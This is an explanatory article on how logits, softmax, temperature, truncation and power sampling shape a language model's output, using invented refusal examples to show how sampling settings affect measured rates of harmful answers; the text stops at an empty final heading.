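# How prompts and fine-tuning change a language model's next-token probabilities

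## What a language model computes: tokens, logits and probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A program picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this loop to produce an essay, a computer program or the answer to a question. People can change the output in two main ways. They can change the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it starts to write, or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights, the numbers inside it. Instructions and examples in a prompt do not change the weights, as Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*.

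Companies that release chat models use prompts and fine-tuning to keep them from giving certain answers, such as instructions for making a weapon. Both methods can make an answer unlikely without making it impossible. A harmful answer that comes up once in 100,000 replies will probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but it will appear about ten times a day in a service that receives a million similar requests daily.

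### Tokens, contexts and logits

A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes. It may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which developers fix before training. Vocabularies have grown over the years: *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. Many developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible byte values and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. The single bytes stay in the vocabulary, so the model can encode any string. Developers therefore cannot rule out a sentence by leaving its words out of the vocabulary, and within the model only the probabilities can make that sentence unlikely.

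The context is everything the model has in front of it when it predicts the next token: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents that the system has retrieved, and the tokens of the reply so far. The network turns all of this into one list of numbers, the context vector. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length, which the model learned in training. The score of a token in a given context is the inner product of the two vectors, which means that the model multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. That score is the token's logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. (Some models also add a fixed amount for each token.)

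In a current model these vectors are long. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes six open models. The largest has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and a context vector of 6,144 numbers, so its table of token vectors holds about 1.5 billion numbers. It computes about 250,000 logits for every token it writes.

Vectors of two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic, as in *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems. In this example, the model should refuse a request, and its reply can begin with only four tokens: "Sorry", "Sure", "The" and "Yes". The context vector is (2, 1), and the token vectors are (2, 1) for "Sorry", (1, 1) for "Sure", (1, 0) for "The" and (1, −2) for "Yes". The logit of "Sorry" is then 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, and the same calculation gives 3 for "Sure", 2 for "The" and 0 for "Yes".

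If the same model is given a harmless yes-or-no question, the context vector might be (1, −1). The token vectors stay the same, but the logits become 1, 0, 1 and 3, and "Yes" now has the highest logit. A prompt changes only the context vector, while fine-tuning can also change the token vectors and how the network computes a context vector from the text.

### From logits to probabilities

Logits do not add up to one and may be negative, so they cannot serve as probabilities directly. The softmax function converts them. It raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides each result by the sum of them all:

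p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. In the example of the refusal the sum is 176.9, which gives these values:

| First token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 5 | 148.4 | 83.9% | −0.18 |
| Sure | 3 | 20.1 | 11.4% | −2.18 |
| The | 2 | 7.4 | 4.2% | −3.18 |
| Yes | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6% | −5.18 |

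The last column gives the natural logarithm of the probability, in nats. In every row, the log-probability is the logit minus 5.18, which is the natural logarithm of 176.9. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, states the general rule that each token's logit equals its log-probability plus a constant that is the same for every token.

Adding the same number to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 105, 103, 102 and 100 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, 3, 2 and 0. A single logit is meaningful only relative to the others, so if fine-tuning lowers the logit of *Yes* by two, we can't tell whether *Yes* became less likely without knowing how the other logits changed.

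Differences between logits do have a meaning. If one divides the probability of one token by that of another, the sum in the softmax cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is

log [p(a) / p(b)] = z(a) − z(b)

This quantity is the log-odds of a against b. Each nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. The log-odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" are two nats, so "Sorry" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Its log-odds against "Yes" are five nats, so it is about 148 times as probable as "Yes".

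Log-odds are often a better measure of change than probabilities. Probabilities must sum to 1, so changing one token's logit changes every token's probability. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the logit of "Sure" from 3 to 5 and leaves the other three logits alone. "Sorry" and "Sure" now have 48.6% each, and "The" has dropped from 4.2% to 2.4%, although its logit is the same. Someone who compared only the probabilities might wrongly conclude that the new prompt discourages replies beginning with "The", but the log-odds of "Sorry" against "The" are still three nats.

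Hydari and Iqbal stress that a model with fixed weights and a fixed context gives the same logits each time, if the numerical conditions are also the same. Chance first enters when the program draws a token. The program can do this by picking a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.839 gives "Sorry", a number in the next 0.114 of the range gives "Sure", and so on. Most systems offer settings that change the distribution before the draw. The best known is temperature, and the figures here use its neutral value of 1.

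### From one token to a whole completion

People who worry about harmful answers care about whole replies, or completions, more than about first tokens. The chain rule of probability connects the two. The probability of a completion y, made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, after a prompt x is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor is the softmax output for one token, given all the tokens before it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses the same formula with the inner products written out, so one line covers every step from the context vector to the probability of a complete response. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.839 and the next three tokens of a refusal have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the four tokens together have a probability of 0.574. Programs generally add the logarithms of the probabilities instead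 of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because the products soon become too small to handle.

The probability of a completion shrinks quickly as the completion gets longer. A completion of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about one in 38,000. A tiny probability for one harmful text is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the same content can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and what matters to a user is their total probability. Nobody can list all these wordings, since there are too many possible texts to search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Aboulalaâ counts roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens.

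The chain rule also explains why an early token matters so much: each token the program draws becomes part of the context for every later step. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model goes on to give the harmful answer in 0.1% of cases after "Sorry", 90% after "Sure", 20% after "The" and 95% after "Yes". Multiplying each figure by the probability of its first token and adding the results gives a total of 11.7%, and "Sure" accounts for nearly nine tenths of that. Raising the logit of "Sure" by two, as before, increases the total to 44.6%, even though the probabilities after each first token are unchanged.

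In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Eric Bigelow and colleagues proposed the idea of forking tokens, which are single tokens that lead to a very different text if the model samples them instead of an alternative. They tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks and found abrupt changes in many of the texts, some of them at tokens as unremarkable as a space. In *Forking Fast* (2026), Bigelow, Zur and colleagues had two models of eight billion parameters answer a hundred multiple-choice questions. At successive points along each answer, they took every next token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 200 continuations from it and recorded the final answers. The mix of final answers stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, then jumped at a few points, sometimes after a single token. With only twenty samples, they could hardly tell a real jump from noise.

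That is decent evidence that forks exist and are sparse. It is weaker evidence about refusals, since the experiments covered only multiple-choice questions, fairly short answers and small models. In the refusal example, the 5% threshold would also keep "Sorry" and "Sure" but exclude "The" and "Yes", and one might expect a leftover harmful answer to begin with a rare first token.

### Entropy and KL divergence

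Two summary numbers come up constantly in this field. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

Entropy is the average negative log-probability of the tokens, weighted by their probabilities. For the four possible first tokens, the terms are 0.147, 0.247, 0.133 and 0.029, which add up to 0.56 nats. The entropy would be zero if one token were certain, and log 4, or 1.39 nats, if all four were equally likely. The exponential of the entropy converts it to a number of options. Here e to the power of 0.56 is about 1.7, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 1.7 tokens.

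Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Let P be the original distribution over first tokens and Q the one in which "Sure" has gained two nats. The four terms of D(P‖Q) are 0.458, −0.165, 0.023 and 0.003, which add up to 0.32 nats, while D(Q‖P) is 0.43 nats. They differ because D(P‖Q) weights each token by its probability under P and D(Q‖P) by its probability under Q, so a reported KL divergence is hard to interpret unless the researchers also give the direction. For whole completions, Aboulalaâ gives a version of the chain rule in which the divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token position, averaged over the contexts that P produces.

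Because of this weighting, the KL divergence between two models can be small even when they differ greatly in how often they give a rare answer, which complicates safety work. Suppose the logit of "Yes" falls from 0 to −10 while the other three stay the same. The odds of "Yes" against any other token fall by a factor of 22,000, and its probability falls from 0.6% to about one in four million. Yet D(P‖Q) is only 0.05 nats and D(Q‖P) is below 0.006, because "Yes" was already rare and the change in its log-probability therefore gets little weight in the average.

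### The stages of training

The next-token distribution of the model people use results from several rounds of training. In pretraining, developers produce a base model by adjusting the weights to raise the probability of each actual next token in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce example answers to requests. Preference training shifts probability towards answers that people, or a second model trained to predict people's judgements, rank higher. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

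The last two categories overlap because reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, belongs to both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) avoids the overlap by using a separate name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for training in which a program can check whether an answer is right. Developers often skip preference training for tasks with checkable answers, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage. The guide adds that reinforcement learning changes the attempts a model already makes, which matters for rare answers because it cannot reward an attempt that never comes up.

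The order of training stages also varies. For its largest model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialised versions, merged their weights into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, compared with 15.1 trillion in pretraining. Readers therefore can't tell much about how a model was trained from the word "fine-tuned" alone.

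Lambert shows the combined effect with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies the name George W. Bush and then continues with scraps of web text about governors, deadlines and calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. One reply cannot show whether the model has lost the ability to ramble or has only become very unlikely to do it. The difference hardly matters for rambling, but it does matter for instructions for a weapon. A refusal that begins with "Sorry" likewise doesn't show whether a prompt or a fine-tune has removed the model's ability to give those instructions or only made them very unlikely.

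## What temperature and truncation do to the distribution

Before drawing the next token at random, most systems adjust its probability distribution using a few numbers called sampling settings. The developer chooses these settings, and some services let the user change them. They don't alter the model's weights or logits, but the same model can refuse harmful requests almost every time under one setting and comply in a quarter of its replies under another. A measured rate of harmful answers therefore means little unless the tester also reports the settings.

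### Temperature

Temperature, written T, is a positive number by which the program divides every logit before the softmax:

p_T(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

The effect is easier to see in terms of the original probabilities. Dividing an exponent by T is the same as raising the result to the power 1/T, so exp(z(v)/T) is exp(z(v)) to the power 1/T. And exp(z(v)) is just p(v) multiplied by the softmax sum, which is the same for every token and cancels from the fraction. That leaves

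p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T)

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the squares so that they add up to one, while a temperature of 2 takes square roots instead. The rescaling cancels from the log-odds as well, so temperature simply multiplies them by 1/T:

log [p_T(a) / p_T(b)] = (1/T) × [z(a) − z(b)]

For the refusal example, with logits of 5, 3, 2 and 0, four temperatures give these values:

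| First token | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 59.8% | 83.9% | 98.0% | 99.995% |
| Sure | 22.0% | 11.4% | 1.8% | 0.005% |
| The | 13.3% | 4.2% | 0.2% | 0.00003% |
| Yes | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.004% | 0.000000001% |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.0005 |

At a temperature of 1, the log-probability of "Sorry" is two nats higher than that of "Sure". Lowering the temperature widens this gap without changing the order of the tokens. The gap is four nats at 0.5, or odds of 55 to 1, and ten nats at 0.2, or odds of 22,000 to 1.

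As T approaches zero, the gap between the top token and each of the others grows without limit, and the top token's probability approaches 100%. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so programs that accept a temperature of 0 switch to greedy decoding, which always takes the top token. Very high temperatures push all tokens towards equal probability, which is 25% each in the example and one in 250,624 with the vocabulary of the largest K2-Horizon model. In a real vocabulary, a token such as "Sure" therefore gains probability at first as the temperature rises, then loses it.

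At any temperature above zero, as Aboulalaâ points out, every token keeps some probability. "Yes" at a temperature of 0.2 still has one chance in 72 billion. (Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a program may round even smaller values to zero.)

### Top-k, top-p and min-p

With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the improbable ones can add up. Aboulalaâ considers a model whose implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. The chance of writing 500 tokens without drawing one of them is about one in four million. Truncation is the usual remedy. The program deletes the least probable tokens before the draw and rescales the rest to add up to one. Three rules for choosing what to keep are common:

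- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the total reaches p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's probability.

Here is each rule on its own, at a temperature of 1:

| First token | No truncation | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, fraction 0.2 |
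|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 83.9% | 84.4% | 88.1% | 100% |
| Sure | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.9% | 0 |
| The | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 0.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 keeps both "Sorry" and "Sure", because "Sorry" alone has 83.9% of the probability and the two together have 95.3%. Min-p with a fraction of 0.2 keeps only "Sorry", because "Sure" is below the threshold of 16.8%, a fifth of the top token's probability. Min-p is equivalent to a cut-off in logits. A fraction of 0.2 keeps tokens within 1.6 nats of the top one, while a fraction of 0.1 would keep those within 2.3 nats, including "Sure".

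Top-k keeps the same number of tokens in every context. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability sits on one token, so a large k also keeps implausible ones. A small k keeps fewer of these, but it excludes good tokens after "The story begins with", where many words would do. The other two rules keep more tokens when the distribution is flat and fewer when it is peaked.

The zeros in the table are exact. At a temperature of 0.2, "Yes" would appear on average once in 72 billion draws, but top-k with k = 3 never produces it. If P is the original distribution and Q the truncated one, the KL divergence D(P‖Q) is infinite because Q gives zero probability to tokens that P allows. D(Q‖P) is finite and equals the negative logarithm of the total probability that P gives to the kept tokens, which is 0.05 nats for the top-p column.

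Truncation does not remove anything from the model, so anyone who can run the model without truncation can sample the deleted tokens again. Deleting some first tokens also may not reduce the chance of a harmful answer by much. With the invented rates of harmful continuations from the earlier example, top-p with p = 0.9 lowers the total probability of a harmful answer only from 11.7% to 10.8%.

When a system uses both temperature and truncation, their order can change which tokens are possible, so two testers could report identical settings and get different results. Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature, top-k, top-p and then rescaling. With a temperature of 0.5 and p = 0.9, the temperature step raises "Sorry" to 98.0%, so top-p removes every other token and "Sure" has a probability of exactly zero. If the program truncates first, it keeps "Sure", which ends up with a probability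 of 1.8%.

### Choosing settings for a test

A tester who wants to know how a product behaves should copy its settings, including whether it applies temperature before or after truncation. If users can change the temperature, the test should cover the range they can choose. A temperature of 1 with no truncation is the natural choice for studying the model itself, because any other setting alters the distribution the model computes before sampling from it.

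A tester who can read the logits can use one set of them to compute the first token's probabilities at any temperature, without sampling. This doesn't work for whole replies, because temperature acts again at every later step and the number of possible texts is enormous.

The rate of harmful answers at a low temperature is a poor guide to the rate at a higher one. Suppose a tester changes the temperature for the first token only, with the same invented rates of harmful continuations as before (0.1% after "Sorry", 90% after "Sure", 20% after "The" and 95% after "Yes"). The total rate of harmful answers is 27.2% at a temperature of 2, 11.7% at 1, 1.8% at 0.5 and 0.1% at 0.2. At 0.2, nearly all the remaining harmful answers begin with "Sorry", so the test rarely samples the opening that produces the most harmful answers at a temperature of 1.

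Taking more samples at a low temperature is of limited help. At a temperature of 0.2, a thousand replies have only a 4% chance of including at least one that starts with "Sure". If none does, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Taking the fifth root of the odds converts this to a temperature of 1, where the odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" are 0.31 to 1. So after a thousand replies without "Sure", the tester still can't rule out that it would begin nearly a quarter of replies at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding is even worse, because repeating the test produces the same reply, and it misses leaks that sampling finds.

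At high temperatures, the model samples more implausible tokens and its text becomes less coherent, so coherent harmful answers may become rarer. Testing at several temperatures is therefore safer than relying on only the highest or lowest.

There is also no standard way to convert results from one temperature to another, because temperature affects some models more than others. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on 200 competition mathematics problems. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 50.3% to 70.1%. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by only 0.6 points and made no difference to a DeepSeek model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Temperature could affect rates of harmful answers differently from mathematics scores, but I see no reason to expect the effect to vary less between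 models.

### The most probable token and the most probable answer

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token (the mode of the distribution) at each step, but the resulting text may not be the most probable complete answer. Suppose a model starts with *a* 40% of the time and *b* 60% of the time. It always continues *a* in the same way, but continues *b* in one of two equally likely ways. Greedy decoding starts with *b* and produces a text with a probability of 30%, although the text that starts with *a* has a probability of 40%.

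Beam search is an older method that looks for the most probable whole text. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each by one token, and again keeps only the most probable. Aboulalaâ notes that it works well for translation, where the input largely determines the output, but tends to give short, bland or repetitive text in open-ended writing. The most probable text is often atypical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about ten tails.

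One can also sharpen the distribution over whole answers without going all the way to its mode. The powered distribution (most papers call it the power distribution) raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α greater than one and rescales:

π(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α

The sum runs over every possible answer y′. Sampling at a temperature of 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so one token at a time.

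A two-token example from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues shows the difference. The vocabulary contains only *a* and *b*, and every answer has two tokens. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6. After *a*, the second token is *a* with probability 0.9, and after *b* the two tokens are equally likely. Temperature 1/2 squares the probabilities at each step, while α = 2 squares those of the four whole answers:

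| Answer | Original | Temperature 1/2 | Whole answers squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.540 | 0.684 | 0.777 |
| ab | 0.060 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| ba | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.107 |
| bb | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.107 |
| Total starting with b | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.213 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, which gives *b* a share of 0.16/0.52 = 0.308. The powered distribution squares the probability of each whole answer instead. The squares add up to 0.54² + 0.06² = 0.295 for answers that start with *a* and 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 for those that start with *b*, so the share of *b* is 0.08/0.375 = 0.213. Temperature squares the sum of the answers' probabilities, while the powered distribution sums their squares, which penalises a token whose probability is spread over many continuations. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses this difference to prove that low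 temperature does not in general sample from the powered distribution.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives the factor that temperature leaves out. The powered probability of a next token v is proportional to p(v)^α × ζ(v), where ζ(v), the missing factor, is the sum of the powered probabilities of all the continuations after v. In the example, ζ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for *a* and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for *b*. Multiplying 0.36 by 0.82 and 0.16 by 0.5 gives the same 0.295 and 0.08 as before. At the last token there are no continuations left, so the two methods agree. After *a*, both assign a probability of 0.988 to a second *a*.

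The gap can be much larger than in this example. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) proved that the two distributions can be almost disjoint even for two-token answers. In an example based on its construction, the first token *a* has a probability of 1/11 and a single continuation, while *b* has a probability of 10/11, spread evenly over 10,000 continuations. Temperature 1/2 lowers the probability of *a* from 9.1% to 1.0%, whereas squaring the probabilities of whole answers and renormalizing raises it to 99.0%.

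### Sampling from the powered distribution

Nobody can compute the powered distribution directly for a real model, because the rescaling needs a sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that needs only the ratio of two probabilities, from which the unknown sum cancels. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25. It then picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after that position and accepts the new version with probability

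min{1, [P(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [P(old)^α × q(new | old)]}

Here q is the probability of proposing one version when starting from the other. After ten attempts the program adds the next block. With enough attempts, the samples would follow the powered distribution exactly.

Karan and Du set α to 4 and tested small open models on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). For comparison, they also trained each model on mathematics problems with a common form of reinforcement learning. Two of their three models scored as follows:

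| Model and benchmark | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
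| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling beat low temperature in every row without changing the model's weights, but it had to generate about 8.8 times as many tokens on MATH500. Low temperature alone produced much of the improvement. For the Qwen model on MATH500, it accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained.

Zhou and colleagues reran the sampler as a baseline for their own, on five models, and averaged eight runs. On MATH500 it again beat low temperature on all five models, by 2.2 to 5.1 points, so the mathematics result looks solid to that extent. On GPQA the advantage disappeared, with the sampler scoring slightly below low temperature on four of the five models. They allowed longer answers on GPQA than Karan and Du did, which may have contributed, but the original gain for the Qwen model was only about seven questions, so the science result doesn't look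 solid.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

Better scores don't prove that a sampler draws from the powered distribution. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026), Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued that practical samplers don't draw from it and mostly search for probable text instead. They ran Karan and Du's method for 400 steps alongside a simple hill climber, which favours the more probable version of a text. As α increased, the sampler behaved increasingly like the hill climber and got stuck instead of exploring.

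They found a similar problem in a faster method, sequential Monte Carlo, which builds many candidate answers in parallel and periodically copies the ones with high weights. With 64 candidates, the weight concentrated on about eight within 64 tokens of each copying step. By the end, all 64 descended from six beginnings.

Talwar and colleagues then replaced the statistical procedure with a crude rule. They generated 16 answers at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept and copied the four most probable. On MATH500, the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.0% at a temperature of 1, 63.1% at 0.25, 70.6% with sequential Monte Carlo and 70.0% with the crude rule. This is good evidence that selection explains most of the faster method's gain. The evidence against Karan and Du's own sampler is weaker because it comes from the diagnostics, not from a benchmark comparison with the crude rule.

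Zhou and colleagues' sampler rewrites text starting from places where the entropy has just jumped, since those are likely to be real decision points. They compared it with drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability, using about the same number of tokens. Their sampler did better in all six comparisons when the competing answers were drawn at a temperature of 1, and in five of six when they were drawn at a low temperature. So it does more than pick the best of many independent answers, although it could still be a better search method that doesn't fully reproduce the powered distribution.

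Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to approximate the target distribution directly, to test whether it is worth reaching. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4% on MATH500, up from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling, and Phi-3.5-mini gained less than it did from sequential Monte Carlo. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers. They attribute this to the target, since every extra token can only lower an answer's probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer is about 13,000 times as probable as a hundred-token one, and raising both probabilities to the fourth power, as the target does, increases that ratio to about 3 × 10¹⁶.

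However, their training loss equals the KL divergence from the target minus an unknown constant. A falling loss therefore shows that the model is getting closer to the target, but not how close it is, so part of the collapse could come from the training. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had more success with a different training method, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 70.1% to 78.5% at the same low temperature. But their method also modifies the target to offset the advantage a candidate would gain by stopping early, so the better result gives little support to the idea that the exact powered distribution is the right target.

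### Does low temperature find the preferred answer?

Sampling at low temperature produces a text in which each token was probable when it was drawn. People sometimes call this text the model's preferred answer, but it may be neither the most probable complete answer nor an example of what the model usually produces.

The refusal example can show how much the two distributions differ. Suppose "Sorry" leads to 20 equally probable refusals, and each of the other first tokens leads to a single text. Each refusal then has a probability of 4.2%, and the text that begins with "Sure" is the most probable complete answer, at 11.4%. The probability of the "Sure" text falls to 0.03% at a temperature of 0.25, but rises to 72% under the powered distribution with α = 4. It would still be misleading to call this text the model's preferred answer, because the model refuses in 84% of cases at a temperature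 of 1.

Testing at low temperature can also make a model look safer than it is at higher temperatures. Suppose the first token "Sorry" has a probability of 40% and always leads to a refusal, while three other first tokens have 20% each and always lead to the same harmful answer in different words. Greedy decoding refuses every time, but the harmful answer appears in 8.6% of replies at a temperature of 0.2 and in 60% at a temperature of 1. To learn what such a model usually does, a tester has to sample at the temperature in question and count replies by their content, not by their opening words.

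## Measuring what a prompt changes

To find out how a prompt changes the likelihood of an answer, a tester can sample replies with and without the prompt and count how often the answer appears. This works badly for rare answers, which may not appear in the sample. A tester who can read the model's log-probabilities can do better by choosing an answer in advance and calculating its probability with and without the prompt.

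### Scoring a fixed answer

The tester splits the chosen answer into tokens and places them after the prompt. In a single pass, without generating any text, the model computes the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it. By the chain rule, the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. The tester then repeats the calculation with a different prompt and the same answer.

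Take the four-token refusal from the earlier example. Suppose a new instruction makes the model refuse more often, but also makes it likelier to choose a different wording after "Sorry":

| Answer token | Old prompt | New prompt | Change (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ("Sorry") | 0.839 | 0.975 | +0.15 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.59 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Whole answer | 0.57 | 0.37 | −0.44 |

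A prompt can make one wording of a refusal less likely while making refusals in general more likely. The tester therefore has to score every answer with the same meaning and add up the probabilities, not their logarithms. It is natural to compare a group of answers A with everything else the model might write, using the log-odds log [P(A) / (1 − P(A))]. If the total probability of refusals rises from 80% to 95%, their log-odds rise from 1.39 to 2.94, a change of 1.56 nats.

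A model can write a one-word answer in several ways, so a tester who scores only "Paris" might report that a prompt suppressed the word when it only moved the probability to "PARIS". Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, therefore adds up the probabilities of up to eight versions of a word: the original, lower case, capitalised and all capitals, each with and without a space in front. For each version, Rana multiplies the probabilities of its tokens and then multiplies by the probability that the word ends there, which excludes longer words such as "Parisian". A reply can begin with only one of these versions, so the sum is the probability that it begins with the word. The sum is slightly too low because Rana counts only the standard way of splitting each version into tokens, and a model can also produce the same spelling with an unusual split.

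The method suits answers that can be worded in only a few ways, such as a single word like "Yes" or "No", or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Long answers can be worded in too many ways to score them all, so the tester still has to sample replies and sort them by content.

### Access to log-probabilities

If a model's weights are public, the tester can read the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary. A company that sells API access to a model may return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none. This can differ between the company's models and change with a new release, so the tester has to check the current documentation for the exact model. The tester also needs to know whether the API can score supplied text, because some of the calculation above is impossible if it scores only text the model generates. Finally, the tester needs to know whether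 the log-probabilities are taken before or after temperature and truncation are applied.

A short list gives only an upper limit for the tokens it leaves out. If a service returned the top two tokens in the refusal example, the tester would see 83.9% for "Sorry" and 11.4% for "Sure". The other tokens share the remaining 4.7%, so the tester would know only that "Yes" has at most 4.7%, when its true probability is 0.6%. If a token drops off the list when the prompt changes, the tester can work out only the smallest amount its probability could have fallen.

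Without log-probabilities, the tester has to sample replies and count how many begin with a given token. Suppose a new prompt lowers the probability of "Sure" as the first token from 11.4% to 1.8%. "Sure" will begin about 114 of a thousand replies sampled under the old prompt and 18 of a thousand under the new one. The standard error of each log-odds estimate is roughly the square root of 1/a + 1/b, where a is the number of replies that begin with "Sure" and b is the number that don't. The estimated fall in log-odds is about 1.95 nats, plus or minus 0.5 at 95% confidence. That is precise enough for many purposes, but if another change to the prompt lowered the probability of "Sure" to 0.25%, there would be an 8% chance that none of a thousand replies began with it.

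### Length, rounding and the choice of requests

Longer answers have lower log-probabilities because they have more tokens. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens corrects for this. The resulting average is a reasonable way to compare how predictable two texts are under the model, but it doesn't show how often the model would generate them. If each token has a probability of 0.9, answers of ten and twenty tokens both average −0.105 nats per token, although the shorter one is 2.9 times as probable.

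Scoring the same answer under two prompts mostly avoids this problem, since the length is the same both times. Looking at the change token by token is still useful, because a total change of five nats may come from one token or from small changes spread over a hundred. A change concentrated in one token suggests that the text could have gone in a different direction at that point.

Repeating the calculation can give a slightly different result, even with the same model and text. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 1000. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first and then 1000 gives 1001. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that the software divides its sums differently depending on how many requests it processes together, so one user's logits can vary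 with how busy the service is. It cites work by He and Thinking Machines Lab, which identified this as the main reason greedy decoding gives different replies on different runs. They released versions of the software that add numbers in the same order regardless of load.

The differences are usually small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured them on mathematics and programming problems with bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI systems, and found that the top token's probability varied with a standard deviation of about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. For "Sorry" at 83.9%, half a percentage point is about 0.04 nats of log-odds, which is negligible beside a change of two nats. Variation of that size could still hide a weak effect, and the errors accumulate over a long answer. bfloat16 also has no numbers between 16 and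 16.125, so a logit of about that size can be off by 0.06 nats. The simplest safeguard is to score the same prompt several times under the conditions of the test and report the spread.

The choice of requests can matter much more than rounding. An instruction may have an effect of three nats on one request and almost none on another, so sampling a single request many times is a poor way to estimate the instruction's general effect. Rana sampled each request sixteen times but calculated confidence intervals by resampling the requests instead of the replies, because sixteen replies to one request are not independent evidence.

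### Why cues add up in log-odds

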